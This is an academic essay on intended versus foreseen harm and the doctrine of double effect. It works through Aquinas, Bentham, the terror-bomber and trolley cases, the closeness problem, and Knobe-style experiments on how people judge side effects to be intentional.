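# Intended and Foreseeable Harm: Why Rules That Judge Only Final Goals Are Hard to Apply

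## Goals, means and side effects, and four ways to score harm

Philosophers call what an agent wants the end or final goal, the steps taken to get it the means, and anything else those steps cause side effects. Any of the three can be harmful, and moral and legal rules differ over which harms count against the agent. Discussions of the subject, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, usually start with the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. He held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided that the person intends only to save their own life and uses no more force than that takes. A rule that asks only whether the agent's final goal was harmful is hard to apply, largely because it is hard to find out what that goal was, even though the rule looks simpler than Aquinas's.

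### The definitions

The final goal is what the agent wants for its own sake. A means is whatever the agent brings about because it helps to reach the final goal. A side effect is a result of the act that does not help to reach that goal. *Ends, Means, Side-Effects, and Beyond* (Enoch 2006) gives nearly the same definitions in a dispute about the invasion of Iraq. Britain said it went to war over weapons and United Nations resolutions, and supporters of the war later pointed to its good humanitarian effects. Enoch asked whether a side effect can justify an act that nobody did for its sake.

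The division is much older than that dispute. Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, explained it using the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel killed the king purely out of hatred, the death was "ultimately" intentional, a final goal. If he killed him in order to rob the body, the death was "mediately" intentional, a means. If he shot at a stag knowing that he was just as likely to hit the king, the death was "obliquely" intentional, which later writers call a foreseen side effect. Bentham distinguished a goal from a means by asking whether the prospect of the result would have moved the agent even if nothing further came of it. The king's death alone would not have moved the robber, who wanted only what he could take from the body.

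Some results do not fit neatly into the division between goals, means and side effects. Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which a host throws a party to entertain friends, but would not have thrown it without knowing that they would feel obliged to help clean up. The host does not throw the party in order to make them feel obliged. Kamm calls such a result a condition of the action. On the definitions given here, the feeling of obligation is a side effect because it does not help entertain the friends, so some side effects do influence the agent's decision to act.

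The terms intended, foreseen and foreseeable do not line up exactly with goals, means and side effects. Intended harm is harm that is the agent's final goal or part of the means. Foreseen harm is harm the agent expected, whether or not the agent also intended it. Foreseeable harm is harm that a reasonable person in the agent's place would have expected, whether or not the agent did. A robber who kills the king both intends and foresees the death, so writers who contrast "intended" with "foreseen" use "foreseen" to mean foreseen but not intended. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, thinks that even this description understates the agent's attitude to the harm. A woman who drinks gin to get drunk, knowing that she risks a hangover, not only predicts the hangover but accepts it as part of a package she has chosen.

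The usual distinction between intended and foreseen harm groups final goals with means and separates both from side effects. In *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Moschella (2023) counts a result as intended if the agent chooses it either for its own sake or because it serves a further goal. Her example is a spy who kills his girlfriend, with deep regret, because she has found out who he is. He intends her death, although he does not want it for its own sake. A rule that judges only final goals would not count that killing, so it is much narrower than a rule about intention. The difference is easy to miss because "he didn't intend to hurt her" can mean either that hurting her was not his final goal or that it was neither his goal nor a means to it.

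### The garage fire

These distinctions lead to four rules, which can all be illustrated by one example with invented units. Bob burns down his own garage to claim the insurance and pay for an operation. The insurer loses 20 units, which count here as part of the means. The fire also destroys Alice's car, a harm of 15 units that Bob expected. Smoke hurts a neighbour, a harm of 30 units that Bob did not expect but a reasonable person would have. The count leaves out Bob's loss of the garage.

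| Rule | Harm it counts | Bob's score | What one must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-only rule | Harm in the final goal | 0 | Bob's goal |
| Intention rule | Harm in the final goal and the means | 20 | His goal and his plan |
| Foresight rule | The same, plus side effects he foresaw | 35 | What he believed the fire would do |
| Foreseeability rule | The same, plus side effects he should have foreseen | 65 | What it was reasonable to expect |

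The fire does 65 units of harm whichever rule one picks, but some of the scores depend on Bob's motive. Suppose he has a grudge against Alice and wants her car gone for its own sake, while he expects the insurance money but is not acting for it. The goal-only score then rises from 0 to 15. The intention score falls from 20 to 15, because the insurer's loss has become a side effect. The foresight and foreseeability scores stay at 35 and 65. Someone who applies the foresight rule mostly needs to know what Bob expected, not what he wanted, and under the foreseeability rule even his expectations mostly don't matter. The agent's mind still matters in some cases under both rules. They count the harm if a gunman hits a target he aimed at but did not expect to hit, or if Bob expects a harm because he knows something a reasonable stranger would not, such as that the neighbour has weak lungs.

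These scores determine which harms to count, but somebody still has to weigh those harms against the good to judge whether an act is wrong. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life does harm as a means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but does nothing wrong.

People come close to the goal-only rule whenever they plead a good cause. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick wrote that when a man commits perjury to save a parent's life, his motive may be good but his intention is wrong. He proposed a broad sense of "intention" that includes every consequence the agent foresaw as certain or probable, arguing that nobody escapes responsibility for a bad result by saying they didn't want it. This is the same as the foresight rule, and by this definition Bob intended to destroy Alice's car.

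Moschella defends the narrower usage and a stricter standard for what it covers. She argues that people's choices shape their character in a way that the side effects they merely put up with do not. She also argues that side effects are unavoidable. For example, someone who stays in to finish a paper lets down the friends who invited them to dinner. A flat ban on damaging anything of value, even as a side effect, would therefore forbid every choice. That seems right about flat bans, but it doesn't justify ignoring side effects, and Moschella still holds people responsible for the ones they could foresee.

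### Judging the act and judging the person

A score of 35 might measure how bad it was to set the fire, or how much to blame Bob for setting it. Permissibility concerns whether an agent may do an act, while blame concerns the person who does it. Enoch separates them with a runaway trolley that is heading for five people and that a bystander can turn onto a track where it will kill one. If turning it is permissible, Enoch argues, then a bystander who turns it because he hates the one, and cares nothing for the five, still acts permissibly but may be as blameworthy as a murderer. Gibbard's *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts* has a milder case, in which a tyrant spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands but deserves no credit for it.

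In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon argues that the two are easily confused because people use the same moral principles to guide a decision beforehand and to appraise afterwards how someone decided. If Bob asks a friend in advance whether he may burn the garage, the friend will want to talk about the fraud, the car and the smoke, and it would be odd to reply that it depends on which of these Bob intends. Once the garage has burnt down, the friend might naturally ask what Bob intended.

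Not everyone accepts that intention is irrelevant to the first question. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a dying patient in great pain who desperately wants a drug that will relieve the pain and also kill him. The only doctor available would give it out of revenge. Thomson thought it absurd that the patient should have to go on suffering because of the doctor's state of mind, and concluded that the revenge reflects badly on the doctor but leaves the injection permissible. In *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, Cavanaugh (2016) defends Elizabeth Anscombe's view that intention matters to the act itself. He argues that the vengeful doctor's injection would be a homicide and not an act of pain relief, and that a doctor who has lost the intention to relieve pain has created her own moral dilemma. Thomson's case seems stronger as an objection to using intention to tell the doctor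 what to do than as an objection to using it to describe what she did.

Scanlon reports the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's doubt about whether the intention rule is the right one for judging persons. A person's ultimate ends clearly tell us something about them, and so does what they will accept to reach those ends. It is much less clear whether it also matters that a harm was a chosen means rather than something the person was only willing to let happen. Bob cheated the insurer as a means to his end and was indifferent to what happened to Alice's car, and it isn't obvious that the cheating reflects worse on him than the indifference.

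The foresight and foreseeability rules differ on whether to count only the harm the agent foresaw or also the harm he should have foreseen. Scanlon's later book *Moral Dimensions* made permissibility depend on what the agent should have known at the time. *Scanlon on Permissibility and Double Effect*, a reply to the book, objects that permissibility is a question for someone deciding what to do, and that the answer should rest on the agent's actual beliefs. The objection has some force, since Bob cannot take account of smoke that has not crossed his mind, but he could have checked the wind. If only his beliefs count, Bob scores 35 if he never checks, and 65 if he checks, sees where the smoke will go and lights the fire anyway. That gap may be fair as a judgement of Bob in each case, but as guidance the rule gives him a reason not to check.

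### Difficulties in applying the rules

To apply the goal-only rule, one has to describe the goal, and nothing in an act marks where its goal begins. Mill faced this problem in *Utilitarianism*, when he answered an objection from the clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies. Davies argued that if a tyrant saves his drowning enemy in order to torture him, the motive makes the rescue wrong. Mill replied that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in more than motive, because the rescue is only the first step of a longer and far more atrocious act. Mill's answer is good, but it depends on where we take the act to end. Bob's score depends on this too. If his goal was to pay for an operation, the goal-only rule gives 0. If we stop a step earlier and say his goal was to get money from the insurer, the rule gives 20.

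Bentham's test helps here, because Bob would not have wanted the money if it had been useless for the operation. But the test moves the goal further along the chain, and most chains end in something harmless. Bentham stopped at the last "exterior" event, so if Tyrrel killed the king out of hatred, his goal was the king's death. If Bentham had gone one step further, to the pleasure Tyrrel took in the death, even that killing would have had a harmless goal.

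The intention rule depends less on where the chain ends, but it needs a boundary around the means. Bob needed a payment, but whether he needed the insurer to be poorer is open to interpretation. The loss counts as part of the means here because one can say that the payment and the loss are the same money. One can also say that Bob's plan would have worked just as well if the insurer had somehow got its money back the next day. On that reading, the 20 is a side effect, so the intention score drops to 0 while the foresight score does not change. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. According to *The Closeness Problem* (2021), a chapter of the book *Intention and Wrongdoing*, it arises because intentions are so fine-grained that in nearly any situation an agent need not intend harm.

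Even when people agree on what counts as a goal or a means, somebody has to infer both from conduct. Roughley's paired examples include two bombing raids that match in all outward behaviour and differ only in what the attackers are aiming at. Outside philosophy there is usually more evidence. If Bob had raised his insurance cover the week before and moved his tools out the same evening, few people would believe in an accident. Bentham noticed that the evidence gets worse as the result gets closer to what the agent admits to. A man who meant to strike you on the cheek and puts out your eye will find it hard to prove that he did not mean to hit the eye. Observers are also biased, since they are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

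A confession would not always settle what someone intended. Thomson also imagined a doctor who cannot tell whether she would be giving an injection only to relieve the pain. Cavanaugh would let her go ahead, because the doctor can at least be confident that relieving the pain is one of her aims. Bob might be similarly unsure. If he never much liked Alice, he may not know how much her car had to do with his decision.

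## Bombers, trolleys and the doctrine of double effect

Philosophers often test the difference between intended and foreseen harm using a pair of bomber pilots. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, supposes that both pilots are fighting a just war and each bombs a military facility next to a children's hospital, destroying both buildings. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility because that will win the war, and he knows that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children because that will frighten the enemy government into surrendering. He bombs the facility only because that is the best way to make an explosion big enough to destroy the hospital. Both pilots make the same movements, are equally certain to kill the children, and win the war.

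A goal-only rule scores both pilots zero, because both have victory in a just war as their final goal. The foresight and foreseeability rules also score them equally, because they count every child's death against both. Only the intention rule gives different scores, because the deaths are part of the terror bomber's means but a side effect of the tactical bomber's attack. Most philosophers who discuss the pair start from the judgement that the terror bomber does something worse. If they are right, a rule has to take account of means as well as goals. Di Nucci doubts this judgement in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. He tested experimentally whether people share it and found no evidence that they do.

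Di Nucci traces the example to a change in British orders during 1940. In June the authorities told bomber crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November they had told Bomber Command to aim at the centres of cities, meaning the residential areas and not the docks or aircraft factories. The real raids are easier to classify than the invented ones because the orders specified the target in writing.

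### Aquinas and the four conditions

The doctrine of double effect is the traditional reason for judging the pilots differently. Under this doctrine, a harm that would be wrong as a means may be permissible as a side effect, if the good is proportionate. Its usual source is Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* (Christian Classics Ethereal Library). Aquinas argued that one act can have two effects, one intended and one "beside the intention", and that the intended effect determines what kind of act it is morally. He held that a private person may not intend an attacker's death, but that a soldier or an officer of the law may, provided he does it for the public good and not out of personal hatred.

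Scholars disagree about whether "intend" here covers means as well as the ultimate end. The Jesuit Vicente Alonso argued in 1937 that Aquinas meant only the ultimate end, so that a defender may choose the attacker's death as a means of staying alive. If Alonso was right, Aquinas's principle was close to a goal-only rule with a limit on excessive force. Mangan replied in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* that Aquinas let public officers intend to kill for the common good. Such an officer intends the death as a means, so "intend" must cover means too. This seems the better reading of the passage, though Mangan admitted that Aquinas tied intention to the ultimate end in another work.

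Either way, Aquinas was writing about attackers, not children in a hospital. Mangan credits Cardinal Cajetan with first explicitly applying the principle to the killing of innocent people, in the early sixteenth century. Cajetan used it to explain how a judge could condemn a man he privately knew to be innocent if the evidence in court was enough to convict him. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas would have rejected any foreseeable killing of the innocent, intended or not. On that reading, he would have condemned both pilots.

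Mangan's own statement of the doctrine, which later writers often quote, has four conditions that must all hold at once.

| Condition | Tactical bomber | Terror bomber |
|---|---|---|
| The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent | Passes, if one may bomb a military facility in a just war | Passes under the same description, but fails if the act is "attacking children" |
| The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one | Passes | Fails, because he intends the deaths as a means |
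| The bad effect does not produce the good one | Passes, because the raid would win the war even if the hospital were empty | Fails, because the deaths bring about the surrender |
| There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect | Passes, if victory is worth that many lives | Gets the same answer, because the same deaths buy the same victory |

Proportion cannot distinguish the pilots, and the nature of the act can do so only if the description of the act already includes the pilot's purpose. That leaves the conditions on intention and on causes. An act that meets one usually meets the other, but not always. *Two Cheers for “Closeness”* (Delaney, 2006) describes a pilot who knows that his raid will help to end the war in two ways, by wrecking a munitions plant and by killing civilians, which will demoralise the enemy. The deaths therefore help to bring about the good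 effect, whatever the pilot is aiming at. Whether he intends them depends on whether their usefulness was one of his reasons for flying, and he may be no more able to tell than Bob was about Alice's car.

The condition on intention also requires the agent to intend the good effect. Sharifzadeh (2022), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Medical Ethics*, objects with the case of a man who tackles a suicide bomber in a crowded market purely for the reward money and accidentally kills the bomber in the struggle. He saves the crowd without intending to, so he fails the condition. Sharifzadeh would require only that the agent not intend the bad effect. That seems right, and it makes the final goal matter even less.

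### How an intended means guides a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman offered a way to tell the pilots apart without relying on moral judgement. According to a passage in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he was mainly interested in the everyday psychology of intention rather than the moral principle. In his version, the terror bomber attacks a school, and the tactical bomber attacks a munitions plant next to a school.

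Di Nucci sets out Bratman's view that an intention plays three roles in a person's planning. First, it raises further problems to solve, so the terror bomber has to work out what time of day to attack and which bombs will kill the children. Second, it rules out conflicting plans, so he will not order a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the children. Third, it guides his conduct as circumstances change, so if he learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he will try to take his bombs there. The tactical bomber does none of this. He has thought hard about the children's deaths and decided that destroying the plant justifies them, but if the children move, he has no reason to follow them.

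This means an investigator can look for signs such as the choice of bombs or a change of course. But the differences appear only when the pilot must make choices that affect the children. McMahan's two pilots drop the same bombs on the same spot, and if nobody moves the children, their flights look identical.

Di Nucci objects that the example leaves out too much about the pilots' beliefs. If each pilot believes that destroying the plant would weaken the enemy and that killing the children would too, then the terror bomber has chosen a murderous method when he had a better one. Di Nucci thinks this choice, and not double effect, explains why he acts worse than the other pilot. The explanation doesn't quite fit, because neither pilot can destroy the plant without killing the children. The terror bomber "chooses" the deaths only in the sense that he uses them as his means, which is the difference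 that defenders of the doctrine point to.

If instead each pilot believes only in his own method, the tactical bomber might have attacked the school if he had shared the other pilot's beliefs. Bratman similarly allowed that his tactical bomber might bomb a school if that were his only option. The two men could then be equally ruthless. Di Nucci's argument is weaker on the separate question of whether their acts are equally wrong, because people can act differently for reasons that reveal little about their characters.

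### The closeness problem

Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, attacked the distinction by arguing that the terror bomber needs the enemy only to believe, until the war ends, that the civilians are dead. If they all got up unharmed the morning after the surrender, his plan would still have worked perfectly. So he intends only that they seem dead, and their actual deaths are a side effect he cannot avoid. The argument about Bob's insurer had the same form.

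Delaney answers that the pilot still has to make the civilians look dead somehow, and the pilot does this by killing them rather than by using holograms or drugs. Killing is therefore his means to the appearance, and the appearance is his means to the surrender. This answer works against Bennett's example, and Bratman's description of planning supports it, since the pilot has to pick bombs that will kill.

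But the philosopher Mark Johnston devised a case to which that answer doesn't apply. An evil enemy sits in an impregnable fortress and can see only screens that register nuclear explosions over civilian targets. The other side sets off such explosions, and the enemy sees them on the screens and surrenders. Here the deaths don't contribute even to the appearance that the civilians are dead. Delaney considers adding a principle that anyone who does something to make people appear dead, knowing that it will kill them, counts as intending their deaths. He rejects it as "backsolving", because it adjusts the meaning of "intend" to get the wanted verdict. The worry is real, given the evidence that people's moral disapproval changes what they call intentional.

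The same difficulty arises in medicine. Catholic moralists have traditionally allowed a surgeon to remove the cancerous womb of a pregnant woman, although the fetus will die, but not to perform an abortion to save her life. Sharifzadeh argues that the first operation meets the four conditions. Removing a diseased womb is not wrong in itself, the surgeon intends to save the woman, the removal, rather than the death, saves her, and her life is a grave enough reason. Writers often use craniotomy, in which the surgeon crushes the skull of a fetus stuck in the birth canal, as an example of the forbidden operation. Yet this surgeon needs only to make the head smaller, and the woman would still be saved if the fetus somehow survived.

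The Catholic philosopher Joseph Boyle accepted the consequence and classed the death as a side effect in both operations. Nancy Davis, a critic of the doctrine, thought one could just as well say the surgeon intends the death in both. The traditional view is that the death is intended in one operation and a side effect in the other. People who hold these three views can agree on every medical fact and on everything in the surgeon's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

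Anscombe tried to stop this kind of hair-splitting with a case about cavers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people behind him can get out either by blowing him up or by moving a rock that will crush him. She saw no significant difference between the two. Saying that one intends only to move the rock is like saying that one is only pulling a trigger. As Sharifzadeh reads her, a harm counts as intended if it follows the act immediately and with very high probability. He objects that this test would also rule out the hysterectomy. It would condemn the tactical bomber too, since the children's deaths follow at once and for certain. With this test, the intention rule is nearly the same as the foresight rule.

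### Repairs to the boundary

*The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of “Closeness”* (FitzPatrick, 2006) addresses the charge from Bennett and others that people can apply the distinction however they like. The solution associated with FitzPatrick depends on whether the means merely causes the harm or partly consists in it. When the cavers blow the man to pieces, that is how he dies; his death is not a further event that the explosion causes. The same seems true of the crushed skull, whereas removing the womb later causes the death of the fetus. This test fits the traditional verdicts well but works less well for Johnston's fortress, because a nuclear explosion merely causes the deaths on the ground, and the bomber could have set off the same explosion over an evacuated city.

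Delaney considers a version of this idea but finds it unconvincing. Metaphysicians have trouble saying when one state of affairs constitutes another, so he thinks that calling the link between explosion and death "constitutive" just renames the closeness that needed explaining. His own proposal starts from the philosopher Philippa Foot's idea that some results are too close to separate. He suggests that the bomber in the fortress case may have a single complex intention, to set off the weapons and kill the civilians. Alternatively, a rational person who intends the explosions may also have to form a separate intention to kill, adopting the deaths as an unwelcome end.

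Delaney prefers to treat the deaths as an unwelcome end, because he finds it harder to make sense of a means that is no use for anything. This is odd, because a final goal is supposed to be something the agent wants for its own sake, and this bomber does not want the deaths. If unwanted deaths can be ends, even a rule that judges only final goals would have to count them, and we could no longer find out a person's goals by asking what they want. Delaney accepts that people can intend something that disgusts them. He supports closeness with reservations, mainly because nobody has made it precise.

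Some of Delaney's cases are more persuasive than his principle. In one, a pilot wants to destroy a weapons cache he cannot see, and aims at nearby civilians because his guidance system can locate the cache from their movements. Tuna fishermen do something similar when they cast their nets over dolphins, which swim above the tuna and are easy to spot. Neither the pilot nor the fishermen gain anything from the deaths. But Delaney thinks that they target the victims, and that this is enough to count as intending the harm. He concedes that a reasonable person could describe the fishermen differently.

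Warren Quinn asked whether harm to victims comes from "the agent's deliberately involving them in something" to further a purpose by way of that involvement, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. He called this direct agency. On this test, it doesn't matter whether the terror bomber needs the civilians dead or only apparently dead, because he is using them in both cases. The surgeon who crushes the fetus's skull to save the mother is also a direct agent, while the surgeon who removes the womb is not, because his purpose doesn't require involving the fetus. The pilot who steers by the civilians also seems to be a direct agent. A pilot who has to bomb through a school to reach the weapons under it is not, because the children are no help to him, although Delaney would be inclined to say that he intends their deaths. Quinn thought direct agency could be justified, but only by a larger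 benefit than indirect harm requires.

The test catches too much in other cases. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is a standard example of someone who foresees a death but does not intend it. Shelly Kagan points out that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that the shover intended the harm, and the soldier uses his own body in the same way. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation also involves the patient deliberately. These acts may well be permissible, but then something other than the absence of direct agency must justify them. In the soldier's case, the obvious justification is that the life is his own to risk. Delaney says that Quinn has essentially given up the traditional doctrine. That is fair, but Quinn's replacement gives better answers about the bombers than the original did, and it does not require anyone to decide whether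 a death and an apparent death are close enough.

### Three trolley cases

Trolley cases have the same structure as the bomber cases, but without the war. In the switch case, which Enoch's bystander faced, turning the trolley saves five people and kills one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a very heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Many people accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the man. The doctrine offers a neat explanation, since the one death is a side effect in the switch case and a means of saving the five in the footbridge case.

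The neatness depends on a generous reading of "means", however. The man's bulk stops the trolley. If he survived the collision, the five would still live, so on Boyle's strict view of intention the person who pushes him does not intend his death. The philosopher Don Marquis used this against Boyle. Boyle answered that the pusher acts against the man's will, and Marquis replied that the fetus in a craniotomy has not consented either. Sharifzadeh thinks Boyle has a better answer, because the fetus is part of what endangers the mother, while the man on the bridge has no part in endangering anyone. That may be a good reason to treat them differently, but it depends on who poses a threat, not on what anyone intends.

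Thomson added the loop case to argue that using someone is not always wrong. In this case, the side track rejoins the main line behind the five, so the trolley will kill them from the other direction unless it hits the one person on the loop. The bystander who turns the trolley therefore needs that person to be there to save the five. Thomson thought that turning it was still permissible, because an extra bit of track could not make a major moral difference, and Scanlon agreed. If they are right, one may sometimes use a person's death as a means to save five, and the doctrine gives the wrong answer in a case it seems designed to handle.

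McMahan has never shared the intuition. He imagines that, after throwing the switch, the bystander discovers she can free the person on the loop before the trolley arrives. On an ordinary side track she would plainly have to free him, but on the loop the five would then die. McMahan thinks she must free him anyway, and that if so, she can hardly have been entitled to send the trolley at him. His variant makes the loop case look much more like the footbridge, while Thomson's description makes it look like the switch. Someone without a firm view already could go either way, so the case is weak evidence for either side.

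Thomson later decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley even in the ordinary switch case, roughly because she is not entitled to impose on someone else a sacrifice that she would not make herself. If that is correct, turning the trolley and pushing the man off the footbridge are both wrong, and the doctrine has no difference between the two cases to explain.

### Whether intention changes what one may do

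Many critics now think that intention is the wrong thing to look at, so even a perfect test of what counts as a means would not satisfy them. McMahan, who helped edit the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, recalls submissions in which junior philosophers dismissed double effect in a footnote as something no reasonable person could take seriously.

Thomson writes that it would be a "queer performance" to tell a pilot that he should decide whether to drop his bombs by looking inward, and Scanlon makes the same point about advice given beforehand. The reasons for and against the raid are facts about the facility and the hospital. Scanlon thinks the terror bomber's intention shows what was wrong with how he decided, but doesn't by itself make the raid impermissible. Kagan also denies that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm can support a special ban on intended harm.

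McMahan replies that hardly anyone who believes in the doctrine has wanted pilots to examine their own intentions. Someone who is trying to act rightly usually doesn't settle on an intention until he has worked out what he may do. The terror bomber already has an intention, and he can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason. He may not, because the children's deaths don't justify anything.

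Scanlon also argues that people cannot choose what to see as a reason. He describes a woman who saves the life of a man she hates, only because his death would enrich his heir, who is her political rival. She may surely save him, and telling her to do it out of kindness would be pointless. McMahan replies that wanting a rival to have less campaign money isn't wrongful. Defenders of the doctrine need to forbid only bad intentions, not unattractive ones. He also raises the case of someone who could save a stranger with almost no sacrifice, but who cares nothing for the stranger and would gain nothing by the rescue. If permissibility applies only to what people can choose, given the reasons they see, this person would have no duty to help, which is hard to believe.

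Frances Kamm puts the objection from the victims' side. If the tactical bomber may kill these children, they cannot complain that the terror bomber kills them for a worse reason, since they would be no better off. In reply, McMahan describes an innocent man whose enemy is about to murder him. You could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may refuse. It does not follow that you may shoot him yourself to keep his organs in good condition for transplant, even though he would have died at that moment anyway. Kamm and Thomson both think that killing is often worse than letting die, so they should accept that a victim can have a claim about how he dies and who kills him, even when it makes no difference to whether he lives. This reply does not work against someone like Bennett, who thinks that terror bombing may sometimes be all right.

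The critics have a stronger case in the malicious bystander, who turns the trolley because she hates the one person on the other track. In *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, Walen uses this case against the legal philosopher Victor Tadros, who holds that her intention makes the act wrong. Walen argues that if Tadros is right, her act is at least as bad as pushing the man off the footbridge, since the person who pushes him is at least trying to save five lives. Yet it seems absurd to call her a murderer when she knows that a decent person could have done the same thing. Walen thinks she is exploiting a moral loophole, which is odious but not murder. He adds that even the harshest hate-crime laws only increase the sentence for something that was already a crime.

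Under a goal-only rule, this bystander acts wrongly because her final goal is a man's death, while the terror bomber acts permissibly because his final goal is a just victory. Anyone who shares both Walen's reaction to her and the usual reaction to the bomber will think the rule gets the two cases backwards.

But her case is also a problem for the intention rule, because McMahan's terror bomber, like her, does exactly what a better-motivated person could permissibly have done. Delaney discusses a reformulation of the doctrine that would excuse her. It makes an act permissible if some justification for it does not involve intending anything illicit as a means, even if the agent does not have that justification in mind. This answers Thomson's worry about looking inward, but it also excuses McMahan's terror bomber, because the tactical bomber's justification is available to him. It condemns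 a terror bomber only if he attacks a school with no military target beside it. Some people will accept this result and attribute anything else that seems wrong to his character. McMahan does not accept it, and he argues that a military commander could rightly send the terror bomber on the mission, as the more skilful pilot, even though the pilot would be acting impermissibly.

Critics of the doctrine still need to explain why terror bombing is wrong. Scanlon argues that killing civilians in war is permissible only when the act brings a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and when the harm is proportionate and as small as possible. McMahan objects that a military advantage matters only because it helps to achieve the just cause, and terror could help to achieve the same cause. He suspects that the difference is that terror bombing uses the deaths of innocent people as a means,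 which is the explanation defenders of the doctrine already give.

### Proportion and the other principles

Davis and Alison McIntyre, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the doctrine, object instead that the fourth condition is vague, because it requires only that the good be weighty enough. They argue that once somebody explains why a particular harm is acceptable, calling it a "side effect" adds nothing to the justification. The familiar example of pain relief for the dying, for instance, depends heavily on the patient's consent. McIntyre suspects that the standard examples have little in common except that each is an exception to a general ban on killing.

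In one of Sharifzadeh's cases, a doctor is preparing to give a patient the hospital's last dose of a drug that will save his life. Two more patients arrive who each need only half a dose to survive, so the doctor gives it to them instead, and the first patient dies. Giving them the drug is not wrong in itself. The doctor intends only to save lives, does not use the death as a means, and saves two people rather than one. All four conditions of the doctrine are met, yet the first patient seems to have had a claim to the drug that the doctor ignored. The conditions don't cover such claims.

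Most accounts of the tactical bomber are also too lenient. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers who foresee civilian deaths must accept extra risk to themselves to reduce the number. The customary rules of war require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and to give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. McIntyre notes that the philosophers' example omits any duty to warn. If a pilot could safely have warned the hospital but didn't, he still did not intend the children's deaths, and he might meet all four of Mangan's conditions as written.

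The charge shows that passing the conditions isn't enough to make an act permissible. It is less convincing as proof that the distinction makes no moral difference. McMahan's two pilots kill the same children for the same cause, and neither gives a warning, so proportion and precaution cannot explain why one seems worse. Real raids are seldom so alike, and an investigator who compares two of them will usually find differences in warning, timing or choice of weapon that matter whatever the pilots intended.

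## Experiments on how people and language models judge intended harm

Experiments suggest that judgments of intention often aren't neutral, because people are readier to call a harm intentional when they think the agent had no good excuse for causing it. This matters for an investigator comparing two bombing raids, who has to settle what each pilot intended, as a neutral question of fact, before applying a rule that depends on intention.

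### The chairman and the environment

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment," and adds that he only wants as much profit as possible. The company goes ahead, and the programme harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help".

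In both versions, the effect on the environment is a foreseen side effect, since it does not help raise profits, and the chairman is equally indifferent to it. Yet 82% of readers of the first version said he intentionally harmed the environment, while only 23% of readers of the second said he intentionally helped it.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who wants to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to his men. When his order moved them into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally, but only 30% said he intentionally moved them out of it when the order had that effect. Across the two experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame in the harmful versions, but only 1.4 out of 6 for praise in the helpful ones. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.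 Knobe suggested that blame might cause the difference, though people could also assign more blame because they see the effect as intentional.

The samples were small, but Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, report that people consistently call bad side effects intentional more often than good ones. Researchers disagree mainly about why people make this distinction.

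### Explanations of the side-effect effect

*Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports three studies in which anger at callous agents did not explain why people judged side effects to be intentional. People who held the agent more responsible were also more likely to call the effect intentional, so a wish to blame the agent may still play a part, even without anger.

The wording of the question may also mislead. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) argues from four experiments that people read a question about intentionally helping literally, but not a question about intentionally harming. Knobe's questionnaire also offered no middle answer. Someone who thinks the chairman harmed the environment knowingly, though not on purpose, may choose "intentionally" because the other answer seems to excuse him. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) also disputes that blame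 distorts these judgements, and reports four studies in which the judgements followed differences in what the agent wanted. If the wording is at fault, better questions would help, but a jury deciding whether someone acted intentionally faces much the same wording.

Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on morality. On his "trade-off hypothesis", the chairman accepts the harm as a cost in exchange for profit, and people consider a cost intentional when someone knowingly accepts it. Help is not a cost, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it. Phelan and Sarkissian (2009), in *Is the ‘Trade-off Hypothesis’ Worth Trading For?*, reported experimental evidence against the hypothesis.

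The psychologists Andrew Vonasch and Roy Baumeister kept the idea of a trade-off but made it depend on whether the harm was justified. *Unjustified side effects were strongly intended* (2017) describes their three experiments, which tested this idea with 660 people. When an agent had a choice and knowingly did harm for no good reason, people concluded that he wanted the harm. When he had a compelling reason, such as ransoming his kidnapped daughter, they thought he intended it only weakly, if at all. Harms that violated a sacred value were especially likely to seem intentional, because few reasons seemed good enough to justify them.

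It can be sensible to infer that someone wanted the harm he caused. If a man burns a neighbour's car to save himself a bus fare, he probably wanted to destroy it. The inference makes less sense for the chairman, who says he is indifferent to the harm. People who infer that he wanted it must either disbelieve him or mean something else by "intentionally".

### What this does to rules about intention

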